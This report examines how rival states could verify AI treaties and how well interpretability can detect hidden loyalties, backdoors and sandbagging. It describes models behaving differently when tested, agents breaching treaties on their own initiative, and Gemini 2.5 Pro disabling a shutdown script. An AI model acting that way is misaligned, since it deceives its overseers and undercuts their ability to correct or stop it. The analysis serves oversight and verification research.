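Rival states could check many promises about AI without looking inside a model. Most proposals would have inspectors count chips and work out what those chips are computing. Interpretability becomes important only for promises about the models themselves, such as that they have no hidden loyalty. Those promises are the hardest to check, and a hostile state could obstruct an inspection in ways that haven't come up in published audits.

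### What inspectors would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Each state would declare its large collections of chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check four claims:

1. The state trained and used its declared models in the way it described.
2. The declared models, data and code comply with the agreement.
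3. Known data centres aren't running large jobs that the state didn't declare.
4. The state has no large hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of doing this, which they call layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on staff interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should eventually cover all four claims, so a cheater would have to get past every layer in use.

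Model internals matter mainly for the second claim. Baker and colleagues do not specify which tests inspectors would run. They suggest that the inspection software could let inspectors run a model without letting them read individual weights at will. That would protect the developer's secrets but could also rule out some interpretability methods.

A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to get it caught. Suppose a state wants to run a forbidden kind of model. Its chance of getting caught would be 90% if it used a hidden data centre, 80% if it secretly used a known one, and 70% if it lied about how it trained the model. If it declared the model openly, inspectors would have only a 30% chance of recognising that the model was forbidden, so the state would do that. If better interpretability raised that chance to 95%, the state would lie about the training instead and face a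 70% chance of getting caught. Interpretability would have more than doubled the risk of getting caught, but improving it further would achieve nothing until the other checks improved too.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) argues that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the report suggests that five years of serious effort could make this possible. States would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a data centre, verified by both sides, to run confidential checks. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify, because the weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

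These conclusions are fairly robust because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that a state could train a large model across many small data centres, and that a treaty might have to cover even the AI that intelligence agencies use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) deals more directly with model internals. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. They point out that inspectors may need to train a model further or examine its internals to evaluate it well. For this, they suggest sending inspectors to a data centre that both states trust to be secure against leaks.

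Other proposals rely on a similar mix of methods. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists records that are hard to falsify, chips that attest to what developers did, and protection for whistleblowers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how states could turn broad goals into specific claims, then verify them through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. Its authors include both Chinese and Western researchers, which is some evidence that experts on both sides can at least agree on the options.

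### Why most proposals start with chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Other ingredients are harder to track. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up very little space.

Inspectors who monitor chips can also get an early warning, because they may notice a huge training run before it produces a finished model. They can examine a model's internals only once the model exists, and by then the state may have copied it. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) points out that detecting a forbidden run after that stage gives the other side information but no warning.

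Inspectors may be able to prevent large training runs without seeing any code. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights. When people use a finished model, separate groups of chips need to exchange little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, which would slow training much more than ordinary use. They warn that the limit could become useless if methods of training across distant data centres improve.

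MIRI's draft treaty shows how blunt an agreement based on chips can be. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. It would have prohibited DeepSeek R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and inspectors would look for breaches through interviews and whistleblowers.

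Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as effectively opaque to people. If that is right, inspectors can't tell safe large models from dangerous ones, so a treaty that stops nearly all of them makes more sense. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might approve models based on their safety cases, but they use computing power as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough.

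Computing power becomes a worse stand-in for ability over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The parties could lower the cap, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller collections of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier proposals did not estimate when this would make enforcement infeasible. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without new training.

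Interpretability might be most useful for deciding when to lift a cap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that clear conditions for relaxing an agreement tend to measure progress on safety less accurately, and that even they may require evidence that is hard to make credible to every party. If the condition were that developers could reliably detect hidden objectives, counting chips wouldn't show whether it had been met. The states would need to test the detection methods together, perhaps on models they had altered for the purpose.

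### Which promises depend on a model's internals

| Treaty clause | What inspectors would have to establish | Main evidence | Need for model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | No training run exceeded the limit | Chip counts, power and network measurements, partial repeats of training | None |
| Ceiling on capabilities | No model can do certain things, even with further training | Behavioural tests and attempts to bring out hidden abilities | Useful, mainly for detecting deliberate underperformance |
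| Ban on hidden loyalties and back doors | A model doesn't secretly serve someone or respond to a secret trigger | Training data, records, staff, behavioural tests | Probably essential for a confident answer |
| Duty of models to obey the treaty | A model will refuse orders that would break the treaty | Behavioural tests, training records, proof of which model is in use | Probably essential for a confident answer |

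Inspectors can check compliance with a computing cap without knowing what a model has learned. For example, they could repeat small, randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match.

A limit on capabilities is harder to check because a model may fail a test on purpose. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, further training exposed deliberate failure better than reading activations did. If inspectors brought out a forbidden ability through further training, they could show the result to officials who know nothing about interpretability. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

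A ban on hidden loyalties makes sense mainly for models that cross borders. People would expect a Chinese military model to serve China, but a hospital abroad would want to know if its medical model did. If the exporter supplies the weights, the importing country can examine them at home for as long as it likes, without a treaty or a visit. Goodfire has examined two Chinese models this way. The importer would still lack a reliable method for ruling out a hidden loyalty or a back door (a hidden response to a secret trigger), but the exporter wouldn't control the inspection.

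For models that a state keeps for itself, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey orders unless the orders would break a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for parts of the treaty that might apply, work out what they mean in that situation, and estimate how likely its plan is to break them. If the risk was too high, it would refuse the order.

A state might want agents that reliably refuse to break treaties, even without inspections. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that could break a treaty on their own initiative, judging that this would benefit their government. Other states couldn't easily tell whether someone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had. An agent that reliably refused would protect its government from being blamed for a breach it never intended.

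Proving to a rival that the agent will refuse is much harder. The agent would write out its legal reasoning, but that may not be how it reached its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do. The models correctly described how a lawyer should identify such a rule, but further questioning showed that they hadn't used that method to reach their own answers.

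Behavioural tests don't solve the problem either. An agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and Scher and Thiergart say that current evaluations can't assess what a model is inclined to do. Repeating parts of the training could show that a developer had trained the agent to follow the treaty, but not that the training had worked. That evidence would have to come from interpretability. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a method for verifying agreements on model behaviour might take "1–100? years" to develop.

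### When the host is hostile

An inspected state can choose which model to show, and it may own the building and computers used for the inspection. It can also shape a model to appear compliant. A government therefore can't use error rates from published auditing games to estimate how often its inspectors would miss a breach by a determined rival.

Fingerprints of the weights can show that a public service runs the inspected model, but a secret military model has no outside users who could ask for that proof. Inspectors would need to account for the state's chips to know that no other model was running. So even a perfect method for reading a model's internals would depend on the other checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice if a country's economy or armed forces were using a much stronger model than the one it had shown, but that AI research and cyber operations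 would be easier to hide.

Sealed hardware could protect both sides' secrets, but MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current AI chips' security features are robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's relevant technologies. Chip companies also tend to put speed before security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

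Another problem is that, in an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors might have to trust a chip that the other side had designed or built. Baker and colleagues think separate monitoring devices would be easier to secure. They can be simple, both states can examine the design, and the inspected state can take some of them apart to check for hidden tools for spying or sabotage. Such devices can help show what a data centre is doing, but not what a model has learned.

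A small, jointly secured computer cluster might be a better place to examine a model's internals. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers, so its inspectors could run probes, patch activations or train the model further on machines they trusted. The inspected state would guard the room and make sure only the agreed results left it. Baker and colleagues list these clusters among the things that still need to be built.

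Both states would have to agree on how freely inspectors could work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information inspectors receive during an inspection, or even physically isolating volunteer inspectors, so that they can follow up unexpected results without leaking secrets. Another option is to use AI agents as inspectors and wipe their memories afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart similarly imagine an "evaluations bot" that the two states build together. The states would have to make sure that the bot had no hidden loyalty of its own. Both could have the bot's weights and training data, so this should be easier than inspecting a secret model, but it would still require methods that can find a hidden loyalty.

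Staff might reveal what the equipment misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a state would struggle to keep everyone on a large project quiet. A hidden loyalty would be harder to expose this way because far fewer people may need to know about it. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer human witnesses.

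### Lessons from arms control

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

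No scientist could have settled the number of inspections, because the number needed depends on how much a government thinks is at stake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 70 suspicious tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. Three inspections would have about a 37% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 68% chance. In the earlier game between two developers, inspection had to catch more than 33% of breaches to deter cheating, or more than 75% if cheating would bring a decisive lead. By those thresholds, three inspections would be enough for a government that thought little was at stake, but even seven would be too few for one that feared a decisive lead.

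The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, shows how inspectors can check a narrow claim without learning much else. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under this arrangement, known as portal monitoring, they could check vehicles and containers large enough to carry a banned missile without touring the factory.

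Portal monitoring works because missiles are large. A model's weights can fit on a portable drive, so inspectors at the gate of a data centre would miss them. Inspectors could instead limit the data that leaves through the centre's cables, but they would also have to make sure nobody carried out a drive.

Inspectors also had to tell two Soviet missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing how its warheads worked.

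Like the neutron detector, an ideal interpretability tool would reveal what inspectors need to know under the treaty and almost nothing else. Daley calls this property "filterability". Raw activations lack it, because they also reveal a lot about how the developer built the model. A single probe score comes closer, but the inspected state would want to know exactly what the probe measured.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with a similar problem. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, whose owners have trade secrets. The inspectors can set their equipment to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. If they send samples away, at least two laboratories analyse them, and each must regularly pass tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. Interpretability has no such network of tested laboratories, although auditing games could provide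 the test samples.

The OPCW's record also shows the limits of inspecting what a state declares. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors then spent years finding gaps in the declaration. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if a state declared some of its models and hid the rest.

The OPCW also gives its members a reason to stay. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the OPCW supports peaceful uses of chemistry, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement could likewise offer its members safe and useful AI systems.

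### Where the comparison fails

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. They judge that interpretability can't yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. A model may also behave differently during an inspection, whereas a warhead gives off the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them.

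Inspectors learn less from watching a state delete a banned model than from watching it destroy a banned weapon. Cutting up a missile leaves the state with one missile fewer, but a state that deletes a set of weights may have another copy.

AI may also differ strategically from nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. Daley warns that a state might expect a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly, and would then have little reason to accept monitoring. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, just as a data centre can serve scientists, businesses and spies. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no permanent system of inspections.

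### How much certainty would be enough?

Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what a state might accept. If the four claims in their plan were independent, inspectors would have to be about 97% sure of each to be 90% sure that all four were true. Cooney and colleagues found that current lie detectors for AI can't support even 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal. Inspectors today could not verify a treaty that required such confidence.

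Governments could accept less certainty if they responded to suspicions gradually. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with ambiguous evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, ask for more access, demand a temporary halt at certain data centres, or impose partial penalties.

States may demand more certainty for political reasons. During the nuclear test-ban debate, scientists found that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban emphasised how easily a country might cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to build the cavity in secret. Opponents of an AI treaty could make a similar argument by citing the many published examples of interpretability probes that failed.

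Daley fears that secrecy and doubt would reinforce each other. A state worried about spying would restrict inspectors' access, leaving its rival less certain. The rival's politicians would then demand more intrusive inspections, which would make the first state worry more about spying. Better tools could make this worse, because a method that reveals more about a model also gives the model's owner more to fear. A probe limited to one agreed question might therefore be more useful in a treaty than a more powerful tool that describes everything in the activations.

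### US-China talks in 2026

No public agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's models. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so mutual inspection is weakening even in nuclear arms control, where it was once well established.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US-China dialogue on AI safety and governance as one of the main results of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but the US had issued no matching statement when the article appeared. The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

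American policy organisations have suggested modest uses for these talks. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two countries share information about new threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. The Center for American Progress wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement after a dialogue planned for September.

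IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a channel for discussing AI incidents, based partly on an existing agreement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. The channel would include consultations and reviews after an incident. It could help the governments tell an accident from an attack, but it wouldn't give either access to the other's models.

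Some people also want to build tools for a stronger agreement. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by China's Tsinghua University, Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, along with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights or data.

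Before such a proof could cover hidden loyalties, the two states would have to agree on what a loyalty looks like in a model's activations, and interpretability researchers can't yet tell them.

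## How good would the tools have to become, and what is useful sooner?

How good an interpretability tool has to be depends on the consequences of its errors. Verifying a treaty that banned hidden loyalties would require far better tools than anyone has today. Some existing tools are already useful to an auditor who only wants to know what to ask a model.

| Use | What the method must achieve | How far current methods are from it |
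|---|---|---|
| Suggesting where to look | Save auditors more time than it wastes | Some methods already do this |
| Supporting other evidence | Catch some problems that behavioural tests miss | Good individual cases, but no measured rate |
| Blocking a release | Rarely flag an honest model | Far off, because researchers have tested too few honest models |
| Proving alone that a property is absent | Almost never miss the property, even in a model built to hide it | No method comes close |

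### Suggesting where to look

A tool that is wrong half the time can still help an auditor decide what to check first. Suppose an auditor has 200 possible hidden behaviours to check, the model has one of them, and each check takes a day. Checking in random order finds it in about 100 days on average. Suppose a tool then picks out 20 suspects, and the real behaviour is among them half the time. If the auditor checks those 20 first, the average falls to about 60 days.

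Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding leads for auditors. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent most of 2024 studying them. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he called them "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't expected. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools such as linear probes did better. Auditors should still try prompting first, since it produced better leads than tools that examine a model's internals in most of the AuditBench trials.

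### Supporting other evidence

Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested shows how researchers can use a model's internals to check a behavioural result. The model's rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. Researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that misalignment rose to roughly 8%. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use, because the change only partly removed its awareness of the test, but it was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable too.

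To be useful as support, a method has to catch problems that the other evidence misses. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 out of 100 models with hidden objectives, and an internal method catches 50 of the same 100. The internal method might catch 10 of the 20 models that passed the tests, or none. Its overall catch rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Auditing games would be more informative if researchers also reported how often a method caught models that had passed good behavioural tests.

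### Blocking a release

Blocking a release can cost an honest developer a lot of money, so false alarms matter much more here. In the earlier example of a regulator's decisions, delaying a release made sense if the chance of a hidden objective was above 20%. If 1% of models have one and the method catches half of those, a flag justifies a delay only if the method flags no more than about 2% of honest models. To show with 95% confidence that a method meets this limit, researchers would need to test it on about 150 honest models without any false alarms, and the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had only three honest models.

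The requirement is much easier to meet if there is reason for suspicion. If a whistleblower or a strange test result has raised the chance of a hidden objective to 10%, the method can flag up to about 22% of honest models and still justify a delay. Testing it on about a dozen honest models without a false alarm would be enough to show that it meets this limit. Regulators could therefore use internal evidence to block suspicious models long before they could use it to screen every model.

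### Proving that a property is absent

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and wants a passed audit to lower that to 0.1%. Even if the method never flags an honest model, it must miss fewer than 1% of models with a hidden objective. To show this, researchers would have to plant objectives in about 330 models and find every one. The result would still cover only the kinds of objective they had planted.

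Examining more of the model might help, but nobody knows how much would be enough. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Even if researchers could explain 99% of a model, a hidden objective could be in the remaining 1%.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

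In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to models | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
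|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box, plus word scores and visible reasoning | Any intentional concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box, with the option to remove safeguards | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, for all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
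| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Interpretability would play a supporting role, with auditors using model internals to look for sandbagging. AAL-3 adds "comprehensive interpretability research" and the authority to examine any system or decision.

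AAL-4 is meant to be good enough for a treaty between the United States and China. If an assumption behind an important safety claim failed, auditors would notice before the failure caused serious harm. Most of what AAL-4 adds to AAL-3 tests the company's honesty, through hardware checks, unannounced visits, several independent audit teams, and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures could expose a secret training run, but not a hidden objective that even the developer doesn't know about. AAL-4 would need better interpretability before it could support claims about hidden objectives, so the target of late 2027 is more plausible for claims about chips and training.

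Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the company. For example, auditors might correctly clear a company's public model while a riskier version runs internally with fewer safeguards. Better interpretability wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the auditors would be examining the wrong model.

The embedded evaluations that began in autumn 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as long stays and interviews with staff. They are well short of AAL-3, under which auditors could follow a concern anywhere in the company. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope.

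### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic set a more ambitious target for the tools themselves. In 2025, Amodei wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term hope was an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards were weak. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious than the company's goal. He bet strongly that interpretability would get there within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

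Amodei saw a need to hurry because AI might be as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and he thought it "basically unacceptable" for people not to understand such systems. He suggested that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that democracies could use some of that time to work on interpretability.

With less than a month until 2027, no published result shows that Anthropic has reached the goal. The company now uses interpretability routinely, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. But regular use doesn't show what share of problems the methods catch. Nobody has a full list of a real model's problems, so the best available measure is how often the methods find planted ones. Anthropic has tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately altered models, though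 it acknowledges doing less of this than it intended.

The company's interpretability team has also moved away from its former main aim of fully understanding how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Much of this research involves catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and finding out why a model did something unwanted.

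Lindsey gives two main reasons. First, recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have created a need for investigators who can work out what a model was "thinking". Second, visible reasoning may be getting less useful to monitors. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, even mediocre tools for examining a model's internals will become more valuable.

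### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that they stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models because this still seemed far out of reach and partial understanding had already proved useful. They now start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

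One group of researchers spent months improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, without learning what the improvement was good for. They also predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but when they tested this, it was mostly false. They recommend auditing games, in which a team looks for an objective planted in a model, as one way to avoid such mistakes, because it is clear whether the team has found the objective.

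Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its reasoning and change its instructions, without examining its internals. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The model's visible reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and when the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

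Nanda now says interpretability is "not a silver bullet" and thinks that understanding a model well enough to be certain it isn't deceptive is too narrow a goal. On this view, checking a model's internals is one layer of defence among several. For example, another AI model could read the reasoning behind any response that a probe flags. No layer would have to be decisive, as long as the layers didn't all miss the same problems.

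Critics worry that the field is giving up too early. One commenter on the post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues argued that nobody could have justified the most important scientific discoveries in advance, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to explain what their work was for. The team accepts that some people should keep pursuing basic science, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

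Seth and Sankarapu described Google DeepMind's change in May 2026 as part of a wider retreat from verification, with Anthropic as the main exception. Lindsey's update weakens that contrast. The change is probably good for auditors in the short term, since both companies are now working on tools for finding leads and supporting other evidence. But it makes proof of absence less likely soon, because fewer people are working towards the complete understanding that such proof might require.

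### Should laws require evidence from internals now?

One argument for an early requirement is that companies will underinvest in methods that no regulator asks for. Another is that lawmakers may copy today's reliance on behavioural tests into later laws, as Seth and Sankarapu expect. Rules have sometimes forced companies to develop technology. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by 90%, a cut they didn't yet know how to make at scale. They won some delays, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

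Officials have no way to measure hidden objectives in AI models, whereas they could measure car exhaust, and so tell whether a car passed, before anyone had built a good catalytic converter. If a law required evidence from inside models today, companies could respond with elaborate reports that reveal little, and they might keep producing them long after researchers had found something better.

In 2025, Amodei opposed a requirement for much the same reason, writing that it wasn't clear what a law should make companies do. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. Disclosure would be more useful if companies also had to publish the error rates of any internal method they cited. Otherwise, a company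 could get credit for using a method that hardly works.

Seth and Sankarapu think internal evidence is necessary, but they too want voluntary trials before any requirement. They name results that would change their minds about the need for internal evidence, such as behavioural evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside models, or oversight bodies accepting records of a developer's processes as enough to support absence claims.

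As with an audit standard, the strongest case is for requiring performance and leaving the method open. A regulator could refuse any behavioural or internal evidence that a model lacks a property unless the developer showed how often the method missed planted examples of it. This would give companies a reason to improve their methods without tying them to today's.

### What could come first

| Step | What it would teach | Main risk |
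|---|---|---|
| Keep saved copies of models | When an unwanted behaviour first appeared | Thieves have more copies to steal |
| Fund auditing games and publish the error rates | How often methods miss problems or accuse honest models | Methods become good only at finding planted problems |
| Give auditors a right of access | Whether poor access or poor methods are holding audits back | Secrets leak, perhaps for little benefit |
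| Run voluntary pilots | Whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's results | Only confident developers take part |
| Narrow the claims in law | Which claims the evidence can support | Regulators stop asking about hidden objectives |

Keeping copies is the most urgent step, because nobody can examine a model that its developer has deleted. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Investigators could compare them to find out when a behaviour appeared, and Seth and Sankarapu's protocol needs an earlier version to show what safety training changed. A checkpoint with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so storing 100 of them at $20 per terabyte a month would cost only about $4,000 a month. Protecting them from theft would probably cost much more, so a law might require only a few from each stage of training.

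Auditing games would do the most to improve the other steps, because regulators need error rates to interpret the results of an audit or a pilot. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research and pilots for the higher assurance levels, and a large collection of test models would be a good use of some of that money. The collection should include models trained to be hard to detect, as well as many honest models, built from different base models so that the method doesn't just repeat one mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly, but a model trained to do so covertly would be a harder test.

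Seth and Sankarapu blame limited access for much of the weakness of current audits, and a right of access would help to test whether they are right. If auditors with full access did no better than auditors who could only query the model, the methods would be the bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw negative conclusions, as financial auditors do. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including who pays them and how they stay independent.

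Voluntary pilots can begin without new laws, and even an unsuccessful pilot would show where a method fails. But developers that expect to do badly can decline to take part, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. A developer that passes may also advertise the result as proof of safety. The pilot's contract could prevent this by specifying in advance what a developer may claim if it passes.

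Legislators could already narrow what developers must certify by law. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that laws can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A developer could certify that it searched the training data, ran certain tests and found no hidden loyalty, using methods that had caught 60% of planted loyalties in an independent trial, instead of certifying that its model has none. An auditor could check every part of that statement. Legislators would still need to decide which uses, such as running a power grid or advising a foreign ministry, are too dangerous for a model checked only with methods that catch 60% of planted loyalties.
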